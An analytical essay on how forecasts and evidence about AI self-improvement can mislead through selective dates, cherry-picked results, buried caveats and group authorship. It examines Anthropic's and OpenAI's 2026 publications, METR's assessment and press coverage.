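Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will design its own successor by 2027, a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2045. These figures summarize her forecast distribution, which is how she spreads probability across possible dates. She tells a reporter that it could happen "as soon as 2027", which is true to her belief that 2027 is possible.

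If a forecaster's "best guess" means the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, a listener who takes it to be 2027 is five years too early. The listener believes the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening by 2027, when she gives it 10%.

Her forecast also gives a 10% chance that the event comes after 2045, so she could just as truthfully have said that it "may not happen until 2045 or later". A listener who took that as her best guess would expect the event 13 years later than she does. She could say one thing to investors and the other to a regulator considering a moratorium, and believe both. The two audiences would come away with dates 18 years apart.

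"As soon as" signals that the date is early, much as "up to 70% off" signals that not everything is 70% off. Listeners who fully correct for this won't be misled, but they would need to know how early the date is. The phrase fits a 1% chance of the event happening by then as well as a 30% chance. People also tend to drop the phrase when they repeat the claim, since "AI could build itself by 2027" makes a shorter headline.

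The early date is the right answer for some listeners. An official who asks how soon the government needs a plan ready should hear about the 10% chance by 2027, just as someone building a flood wall should hear about the worst flood in a century. An investor who asks when the product will arrive needs the middle of the distribution. Giving all three dates is safest and takes one sentence.

The phrase "as soon as 2028" also protects the forecaster, as other hedges do. If nothing has happened by 2028, she can switch to "as soon as 2029" without retracting anything. One outcome can't refute a stated 10% chance either, but if she states many such probabilities, others can score her record.

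### Three measurements out of ten

Selecting evidence can mislead readers in the same way as selecting dates. Suppose a company honestly measures how much faster AI makes ten parts of its research, and gets 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, where 2 means twice as fast. The average is 2.0, but the company publishes only the top three results, which average about 3.2. All three are correct, but a reader who takes them as typical will think that AI adds more than twice as much speed as it does.

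Even the honest average makes the company's speed-up look larger than it is if the work has to go through all ten parts in turn, because the slow parts then take up most of the time (Amdahl's law). If each part used to take a year, the whole job took ten years and now takes about 5.8, an overall speed-up of only 1.7. The reader who assumed 3.2 throughout would expect a little over three years.

Some of the exaggeration can come from luck. If the ten results were rough measurements of a single underlying speed-up, the highest would tend to be those that chance errors had pushed up, so publishing the top three would select for error. The exaggeration grows as a company takes more measurements, because the top three of a hundred results will usually be more extreme than the top three of ten.

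A reader who knows how the company chose can correct for much of this. Suppose she knows that there were ten measurements, that she is looking at the top three, and that AI never slowed the work down. Each of the missing seven must then be between 1 and 2.5, so the average of all ten is between 1.65 and 2.7, a range that includes the true figure of 2.0. If there might have been a hundred measurements, the average could be as low as about 1.07. The number of measurements is therefore the most useful thing she could learn, but companies have little reason to disclose it.

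### Why silence might give the company away

Economists have argued that selection of this kind should be self-defeating. Sanford Grossman, in a 1981 paper on warranties and product quality, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever they disclose. If buyers are sceptical enough, they treat silence as bad news, so nearly every seller discloses.

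The same ten numbers show how this happens if each is the result of a different company's only measurement. Everyone knows that each company has a result and what the ten results are, but not which company got which. At first no company publishes, so listeners assume that each has the average result. Any company with a better result than listeners assume gains by publishing.

| Results still unpublished | What listeners assume about a silent company | Results now worth publishing |
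|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.0 | 2.5, 3, 4 |
| 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2 | 1.5 | 1.6, 1.8, 2 |
| 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.3, 1.5 |
| 1.1, 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | None |

Each time the better companies publish, the silent ones look worse, which gives the best of the silent ones a reason to publish too. Eventually only the company with 1.1 is silent, and its silence doesn't help it, because everyone can work out what it is hiding. A single company with ten measurements faces the same pressure if its listeners know about all ten.

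Listeners seldom know this about AI companies. Nobody outside has a list of the measurements a company has made or the forecasts its staff have written down, so outsiders can't tell when a result is missing. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that bad news can stay hidden when listeners aren't sure that there is any news. If each of the ten companies has only a 50% chance of having measured anything, a silent company may have nothing to report, and listeners can't conclude from its silence that it got a bad result. Listeners who work through the example will estimate about 1.78 for a silent company. Companies that got 1.8 or more will publish, while those that got 1.6 or less will keep quiet and let people think that they might not have measured anything. The hidden results average 1.34.

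The claims also have to be checkable, and many of a company's claims aren't. Outsiders can't rerun an experiment on an unreleased model. It's even harder for them to verify that a forecaster's middle date is 2032, because the only evidence is what she says. A company may also have a legitimate reason to withhold information, such as keeping its methods from rivals, so even a visible gap is ambiguous. When Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful in its November study, readers knew that something was missing, but they couldn't tell whether it was embarrassing or just confidential.

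Sceptical listeners also need to know what the speaker wants them to believe. A car buyer knows that the dealer wants the car to seem good, but an AI company may want investors to think that recursive self-improvement is close and regulators to think that it is manageable. The same unpublished result could therefore help the company's case with one audience and hurt it with the other.

Grossman and Milgrom's argument should work best where outsiders know what to expect. If every major laboratory reports its score on a particular test, outsiders may suspect that a laboratory that leaves it out scored poorly. Direct questions can also bring out withheld information. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Schweitzer and Croson in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who didn't ask about problems never heard about the drive, and those who asked were far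 more likely to be told the truth, although some sellers lied. Similarly, it is harder to palter when asked "How many other measurements did you make?" than when asked "How fast is progress?"

A company can also gain by choosing its tests, even if it publishes every result and its audience understands what it is doing. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using an example of a prosecutor and a judge whose numbers also work for a company and its investors. In the company's case, investors think there is a 30% chance that it is on track for recursive self-improvement, and they will invest if the chance reaches 50%. The company promises to publish the result of a test that it is certain to pass if it is on track and has a 3/7 chance of passing if it isn't. It will pass 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and half of those passes will occur when it is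 on track, so a pass raises investors' estimate to exactly 50%. With a perfectly accurate test, they would invest only 30% of the time. This isn't strategic amplification, because investors end up believing what the company should believe after seeing the result. But it depends on the promise to publish a failure. If the company can drop a failed test without investors knowing that there was one, it is again selecting which results they see.

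### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The best-documented accusation of selection at an AI company concerns jobs, not recursive self-improvement. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research that made AI look bad. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* said the claim involved negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had reportedly quit over it. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. He left in September, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). WIRED reported that in a parting message to colleagues he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

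OpenAI disputed this. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team does rigorous work on how AI is affecting the economy, including where it may cause disruption. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had told staff in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. He argued that a company that puts AI into the world has to build solutions as well as publish research about problems.

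There had been friction over publishing research at OpenAI before. Miles Brundage left in October 2024, and the economists on his team moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024) noted then that Brundage was not the first person there to have trouble over research they wanted to publish. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company.

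A second round of accusations came in spring 2026, when Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had killed or sidelined five research projects. Kyle Saunders writes in *AI Politics 13* that they covered AI's environmental impact, the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT, the gap between urban and rural use, how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasting. Sun's sources were anonymous. They described one version of the policy as not releasing anything about a problem until OpenAI had a solution. Lehane said on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders points out that Lehane didn't deny that some kinds of research had lost priority.

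Lehane told an interviewer quoted by Fortune (2026) that "our job at OpenAI and in the AI space" is to explain to people why AI is going to be really good for them. WIRED had reported that Chatterji, who ran the economic research, answered to him. That arrangement gives the person responsible for persuading the public some power over what the researchers publish. It makes it easy to publish findings selectively, but it doesn't show that any particular finding was suppressed.

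The accusations also mix two practices. If OpenAI withheld a finished study because the answer was unwelcome, that is the same kind of selection as in the example of the ten measurements. Lehane would have been choosing what the company found out, rather than hiding a result, if he stopped a project before anyone knew the answer. Saunders thinks the reporting suggests that OpenAI produced long-run forecasts and withheld them, but "killed or sidelined" could describe either practice. Saunders also grants that long-run forecasting about such a new technology is premature enough that reasonable researchers could doubt it was worth doing.

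If the reports are accurate, they support the claim that a leading AI company may filter true findings by their effect on the public. But they don't show that OpenAI has exaggerated how soon AI will improve itself. Hiding evidence of job losses makes AI look more benign, and could even make it look less powerful.

OpenAI's economists still publish. On November 16, 2026, the company released a survey from a pilot in which more than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT. The participants estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*. OpenAI would have released this result whether it published everything or only good news. To tell which it does, an outsider would need a list of the studies its economists started.

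## Two company documents read line by line

Outsiders have no list of the studies an AI company started, but they can check how it presents the evidence it did publish. They can compare each prominent figure with the company's own caveat about it and ask which a hurried reader would remember. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and an essay OpenAI's chief scientist published in November 2026 both contain enough figures and caveats to make this comparison worthwhile.

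### Anthropic's figures and their caveats

In the third paragraph of its document, Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Much later, below a chart, it admits that this overstates the real gain in productivity. There it uses a different baseline, the code an engineer merged per day in 2024. Output was already rising in 2025, so the two baselines shouldn't give quite the same multiple, though the difference is probably small.

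The footnote to the claim that Claude writes more than 80% of the merged code is evidence that Anthropic does not always choose its biggest number. The company's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, but Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used the lower figure, for code that reached production.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question sensibly covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, not extra work they took on because AI made it easy. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower". It explained in a footnote that many respondents may not have thought the question through, and that METR had shown that developers can overestimate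 how much AI helps them.

The footnote understates METR's result. In its 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, saying the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

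The largest multiple comes from a test that Anthropic repeats for every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Favaro and Clark conclude that Claude has gone "from super helpful to superhuman in under a year" at this part of research.

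Their footnote to that passage says that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it "is not the figure to anchor on". Slow starting code would make everybody's multiple bigger. They recommend comparing models with each other and with the human researcher instead. This is reasonable, but we can't tell how far a person would get in a week from how long they take to reach fourfold.

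Another test concerned research judgment. Anthropic searched real working sessions and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. For each one, it showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

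The comparison puts the people at a disadvantage because Anthropic picked moments where they had gone wrong. Favaro and Clark say in the main text that the comparison isn't like for like, but they put the most useful number in a footnote. On 127 other moments, where the person's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

If a share *w* of research decisions are like the first group and the rest are like the second, Claude's suggestion would be better in a fraction 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) of cases. That exceeds one half only if more than 68% of researchers' decisions are detours. If the two kinds were equally common, Claude's suggestion would be better 42% of the time. This estimate is rough because real decisions don't divide neatly into two groups and the 20% isn't a figure for Mythos Preview alone. The rise from 51% to 64% is sounder evidence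 because each model was tested on the same moments, and Anthropic presented the result mainly as a sign of improvement.

Anthropic omits a caveat from a line that it displays separately from the text. In the text, it writes that there "isn't full consensus" among staff about the quality of Claude's code, but that many believe it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is roughly equal now. In the separate line, Anthropic states both judgments as facts and changes the forecast from "better within the year" to "strictly better within the year".

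Favaro and Clark also write that the length of the tasks AI can "reliably" complete has been doubling about every four months, but they explain in a footnote that the measure requires success only half the time. They add that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, which supports the claim about growth. However, a model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time can complete only shorter ones 80% of the time.

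They handled other results more evenly. In April, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, and recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. In the same paragraph, they disclosed that the agents worked for 800 cumulative hours, that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and that people chose the problem and the scoring method.

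Except for the footnote about the 80% figure, the qualifications mostly make Claude look less impressive, and several appear where fewer people will look. Someone who reads only the opening, the charts and the display lines will come away with a higher estimate of Claude than someone who reads everything. This selection by prominence can happen even when a company withholds nothing.

### What the press kept, and Anthropic's defence

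Nolan reported the 80% and eightfold figures in Fortune the next day but left out the warning that the eightfold figure overstates productivity. She didn't use the fourfold, 52-fold or 64% figures, so her readers didn't need the caveats attached to them. She did say that Anthropic had not yet reached recursive self-improvement and that its proposed pause depended on other companies stopping too.

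The press changed the forecast's timing more than its numbers. Anthropic's phrase "sooner than most institutions are prepared for" could be true of something ten years away if the institutions are slow enough. Fortune's headline said that AI "could soon build itself", and Scientific American's also used "could soon". Journalists wrote those headlines, but Anthropic chose to put the eightfold figure at the top of its document without the caveat, and anyone who works with the press knows that reporters on deadline rely on the top.

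Anthropic has a good defence. It disclosed the 127 strong moments, which nobody outside the company could otherwise have known about, and a company determined to mislead would have left them out. The document's opening includes its most important qualification, that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable. Any document has to put something first, and footnotes are a normal place for details of method. The displayed staff quotations aren't all flattering either. One employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

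The report also has a section headed "What if we're wrong?" and a scenario in which progress stalls. In that scenario, exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, research judgment may not come from more computing power and data, and shortages of chips or electricity might delay progress. Favaro and Clark say that they include it "for completeness, but we don't believe it's likely", and they had no duty to present it as more likely than they believe it is. Their reason is that every capability they can measure has followed the same curve, and they haven't seen it bend. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because an S-curve also looks exponential until it bends.

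The defence shows that Anthropic didn't hide the caveats, but it doesn't explain why the display line leaves one out. An editor may simply have wanted a shorter sentence, or someone may have wanted readers to miss the disagreement among staff. The published text would be the same either way. Earlier drafts, with comments on why people moved or cut sentences, would be much better evidence of intent.

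### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Favaro and Clark gave no figure for how much AI had sped up Anthropic's overall progress, which is what matters most for recursive self-improvement. Lines of code measure a much earlier step toward that progress. Claude may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and people may ask it for code they would never have written themselves. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the work. Anthropic presented this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fixes were useful, but the line count would have risen by the same amount if they hadn't been.

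Even useful code is only one input to research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and she can now write the same code eight times as fast, what used to be a week's work takes her 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 weeks. Overall, she works about 1.8 times as fast.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, gives two reasons why progress speeds up less than researchers do. First, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of each, so making researchers four times as fast only doubles the rate at which they find better methods. Second, progress also comes from training each new model with more computing power. If the two sources used to contribute equally, doubling the rate of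 progress from better methods makes overall progress (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 times as fast.

| How much faster researchers work | How much faster they find better methods | How much faster AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (eightfold code and nothing else) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (the staff's own estimate in March) | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

These assumptions are crude, and AI helps with much more than coding, so the first row isn't an estimate of Anthropic's real speed-up. It does show how code output can rise eightfold while progress gets only a fifth faster. In its April safety documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had estimated that AI was making its progress well under twice as fast. Including that estimate in the June report would have helped readers more than most of the multiples the report contains.

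### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models and controlled the access.

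METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
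| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

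METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at the current pace, but thought that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It also notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not tell us much about messier work. The Associated Press summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave METR's estimate as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's eightfold figure had lost its qualifications in the same way, although METR, unlike Anthropic, had no shares to sell.

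Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing and that someone outside Anthropic has seen it, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation. METR said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

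METR's estimate makes it harder to dismiss the June report as hype. If progress had roughly doubled by October, Anthropic was right that AI was speeding up its own development in an important way. On Cotra's assumptions, a doubling requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast, and probably about ten times by now, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. She found that this matched informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold speedup. The agreement is not very strong evidence, since those reports have the same weakness as the March poll.

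Anthropic's caution about the same question could mislead in the other direction. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

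The factor of two matters because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's wording made progress look faster in June and slower in August. A company that always exaggerated its speed wouldn't do that. The difference could come from a company adjusting its emphasis for each audience, or from two teams of writers who never compared drafts.

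### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI developers should track one measure of progress, log-perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own record as a first step. Log-perplexity is also known as pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

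Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explained the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a text that the model hasn't seen, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

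A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. Raising e to the power of minus the log-perplexity gives an average probability, specifically the geometric mean. Most of the values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The figure for the unreleased model comes from *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

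| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| An unreleased OpenAI model | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The probabilities change very little, yet the models' abilities changed enormously, which makes the last row hard to assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. If nobody predicted the abilities that appeared at 0.76, we should be cautious about anyone's expectations for 0.69.

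Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR with Tom Cunningham, the economist who had left OpenAI a year earlier. They fitted two straight lines to the values for 13 models, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the newer rate and almost a year and a half at the older one. The expectation of further breakthroughs soon therefore depends a lot on a line that covers only about nine months.

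"Seven times faster" is also easy to misunderstand because it describes loss, which misses some gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Because the loss record leaves out that gain, it makes progress before 2026 look slower than it was, and the bend in 2026 look sharper than any change in what the models could do.

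The measurement itself may have problems. OpenAI used unseen code from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI admits the amount is small. If OpenAI's recent models wrote some of that code, closely related models might predict it unusually well. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, and he mentioned a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Raschka wanted to see the same values plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help show whether OpenAI had found better methods or just used more computing power.

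Still, this evidence is less selective than a handful of impressive multiples. OpenAI published a series that uses the same test throughout, goes back to GPT-3.5 and includes three years of very little improvement, and METR could draw its own lines through the points. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's other test sets show the same bend, because they haven't seen them. By early December Anthropic had also shared loss measurements, according to Lorica, which makes it harder for other companies to justify keeping their records private.

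### "As soon as 2027"

The most quotable sentence in Pachocki's essay is a forecast. After describing how AI began to produce a stream of results in mathematics, he wrote that we "could conceivably see a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements as soon as 2027". The sentence is compatible with almost any probability because it combines "could", "conceivably" and "as soon as". Such advancements wouldn't have to be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, since people could still be choosing the goals and running the company's research.

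"Avalanche" and "2027" are much easier to remember than the hedges. The headline in 自由時報, which was about AI speeding up its own development, kept "as soon as" but dropped "could conceivably". The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 published *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), which puts a possible avalanche-like acceleration of deep learning research "around 2027". That wording turns the early end of a range into the middle. The headline above the article itself began with the claim that humanity doesn't have much time left.

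Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story, led with the policy proposal and left 2027 out of its headline. The essay made it easy to lead with that date, but editors were free to choose another lead.

Pachocki was open about wanting to influence people. He wrote that publishing the measurements would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. His willingness to give competitors this information is some evidence that he meant what he said about safety. It is weaker evidence of how likely he thought the forecast was, because an early date makes limits seem more urgent whether he thinks 2027 is likely or barely possible. If he had given a probability with the date, readers could have seen how much of that urgency reflected his own expectations.

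## How a company can say what none of its employees believes

Jakub Pachocki signed his essay, so whether it is sincere depends on what one person believes. Anthropic's June report is harder to attribute because Favaro and Clark wrote "we" throughout, which could mean the two of them, their institute or the whole company. A report like this is a group assertion, a statement that an organization makes in its own name through an authorized text or speaker.

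A group's statement can differ from what its members think, even if nobody plans it. Colleagues may agree on each step of an argument but not on its conclusion. A text may change a little each time someone edits it. Or the company may let an employee with unusual views speak for it.

### Accepting every premise and rejecting the conclusion

Suppose a company will predict that AI will design its own successors by 2030 if and only if the company accepts three premises. The premises are that the current trend in AI abilities will continue, that training can give AI good research judgment, and that there will be enough computing power. Three employees vote on them, and each doubts the premise they know most about.

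| | Trend continues? | Judgment can be trained? | Enough computing power? | AI designs its successors by 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Researcher | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chip buyer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every premise passes by two votes to one. If the company draws the conclusion that follows from these premises, it will predict something all three employees reject, even though they all voted honestly and reasoned correctly.

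List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In their example, three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution, and their votes form the same pattern. Legal scholars had already found the problem in courts. Two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and two may find that the defendant did what such a contract would forbid, but only one finds both and so holds the defendant liable.

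Methods other than majority voting also have this problem. List and Pettit considered every rule that turns individual yes-or-no judgments into collective ones, works for any combination of consistent individual views, gives everyone equal weight, and treats every proposition in the same way. They proved that no such rule can guarantee a set of collective judgments that is complete and consistent and includes whatever follows from it.

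A company therefore has to give something up. It can vote only on the premises, which means treating propositions differently and risking a prediction that nobody believes. It can let the chief executive decide, which means treating people differently but ensures that at least one person believes the prediction. It can also accept having no view on some questions. With three premises and a conclusion, requiring majorities of more than three quarters is enough to prevent contradictions. For three employees that means unanimity, so the company would state only what they all agree on, rejecting the prediction and taking no position on any of the premises.

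The dilemma can't arise if employees differ only in how optimistic they are about everything. List showed that if an odd number of people can be lined up so that, on every proposition, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no, the majority's judgments match those of the person in the middle. For the dilemma to arise, a company needs specialists who each worry about a different obstacle, and AI companies employ many of them.

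Companies aren't known to vote on premises, but Pettit describes a more likely way to get the same result in *Groups with Minds of their Own*. An organization that settles questions one at a time eventually meets a new question that its earlier answers have already decided. A company might announce in January that the trend will continue, in April that research judgment can be trained, and in June that it has secured enough computing power. When a reporter asks in September whether AI will soon design its own successors, the company can hardly say no, even if different people were behind each announcement. It could retract one of the earlier statements, but companies are reluctant to do that in front of investors. Pettit accepts that a group that insists on consistency may endorse a conclusion that its members, "perhaps even all of them", reject.

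The same procedure can also hide a belief that everybody shares. Suppose there are three possible routes to AI that designs its successors, any one of which would be enough, and each of the three employees believes in a different one. All three employees expect such AI, but each route loses by two votes to one, so the company concludes that it won't happen.

### One set of opinions, four forecasts

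List and Pettit left degrees of confidence aside, but forecasters mostly work with them. Suppose each "yes" in the table stands for a probability of 90% and each "no" for 20%, and each employee considers the premises independent, so that learning one was true wouldn't change their estimate of the others. Each employee then puts the chance of the conclusion at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162, or about 16%.

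The company could instead average the three estimates for each premise, which gives (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.67. Multiplying the averages gives 30%, nearly twice what any employee believes. Other methods give figures even further from what the employees believe.

| How the company combines its employees' estimates | Chance of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| For each premise, use the figure of the employee who doubts it, then multiply | 0.8% |
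| Ask each employee for the chance of the conclusion, then average | 16% |
| Average the estimates for each premise, then multiply | 30% |
| Take the middle estimate for each premise, then multiply | 73% |

The 73% comes from taking the median, or middle estimate, on each subject. Forecasters often use the median because it limits the effect of a single unusual opinion. Here, though, each employee holds the unusual opinion on the subject they know best, so the median discards every expert's doubt. An analyst who wanted a high number could choose this method and defend it as common practice.

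As a report of what the employees think, 16% is the only defensible figure, since they all agree on it. Each employee seriously doubts one of the three premises and is confident in the other two. The 30% figure is wrong because it comes from averaging their opinions on each premise separately, which dilutes each serious doubt with the confidence of two colleagues who seriously doubt a different premise.

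The premises probably aren't independent. For instance, if training can give AI good research judgment, the trend is more likely to continue. That would raise each employee's estimate of the conclusion, but never above 20%, because a conclusion that needs all three premises can't be more likely than the least likely of them. So none of the three could consistently believe 30%, however they think the premises are connected.

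16% is not necessarily the best forecast. If each doubter is right to be worried, 0.8% is closer to the truth, and if they are all worrying too much, 73% may be closer. A company could reasonably publish a figure that none of its employees believes, as long as it explained how it got there. Otherwise, readers who see "we put the chance at 30%" will assume that someone at the company believes the chance is 30%.

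### Twenty-five names

Companies more often depart from their employees' views in the ordinary process of writing together. The credits of Anthropic's June report list 25 people: two authors, an editor, three people who made the visuals, two who collected data for the visuals, and 17 who gave feedback. Others may have contributed without being credited. So many readers usually help, because they catch mistakes, and some of the report's caveats may well be there because one of them insisted. The credits don't show who changed what, or whether anybody disliked a sentence and let it pass.

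An invented example shows how edits can change a forecast. A forecasting team writes: "We think there is about a 30% chance that AI will design its own successors by 2030, though some of us expect research judgment to hold it up for longer." An editor cuts the second half because a later section covers the disagreement. Someone in communications changes "about a 30% chance" to "a real chance", fearing reporters will quote the number without its context. A lawyer changes "by 2030" to "in the coming years" to avoid tying the company to a date. Finally, a designer who needs a short line to display beside the text writes "AI will design its own successors", assuming readers will also see the full sentence.

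Everybody had a decent reason for their change, but nobody on the forecasting team would have written the resulting sentence. The lawyer meant to be cautious, and the lawyer's change does lower the company's legal risk, but it also removes the only part of the sentence that people could have used to show the forecast was wrong.

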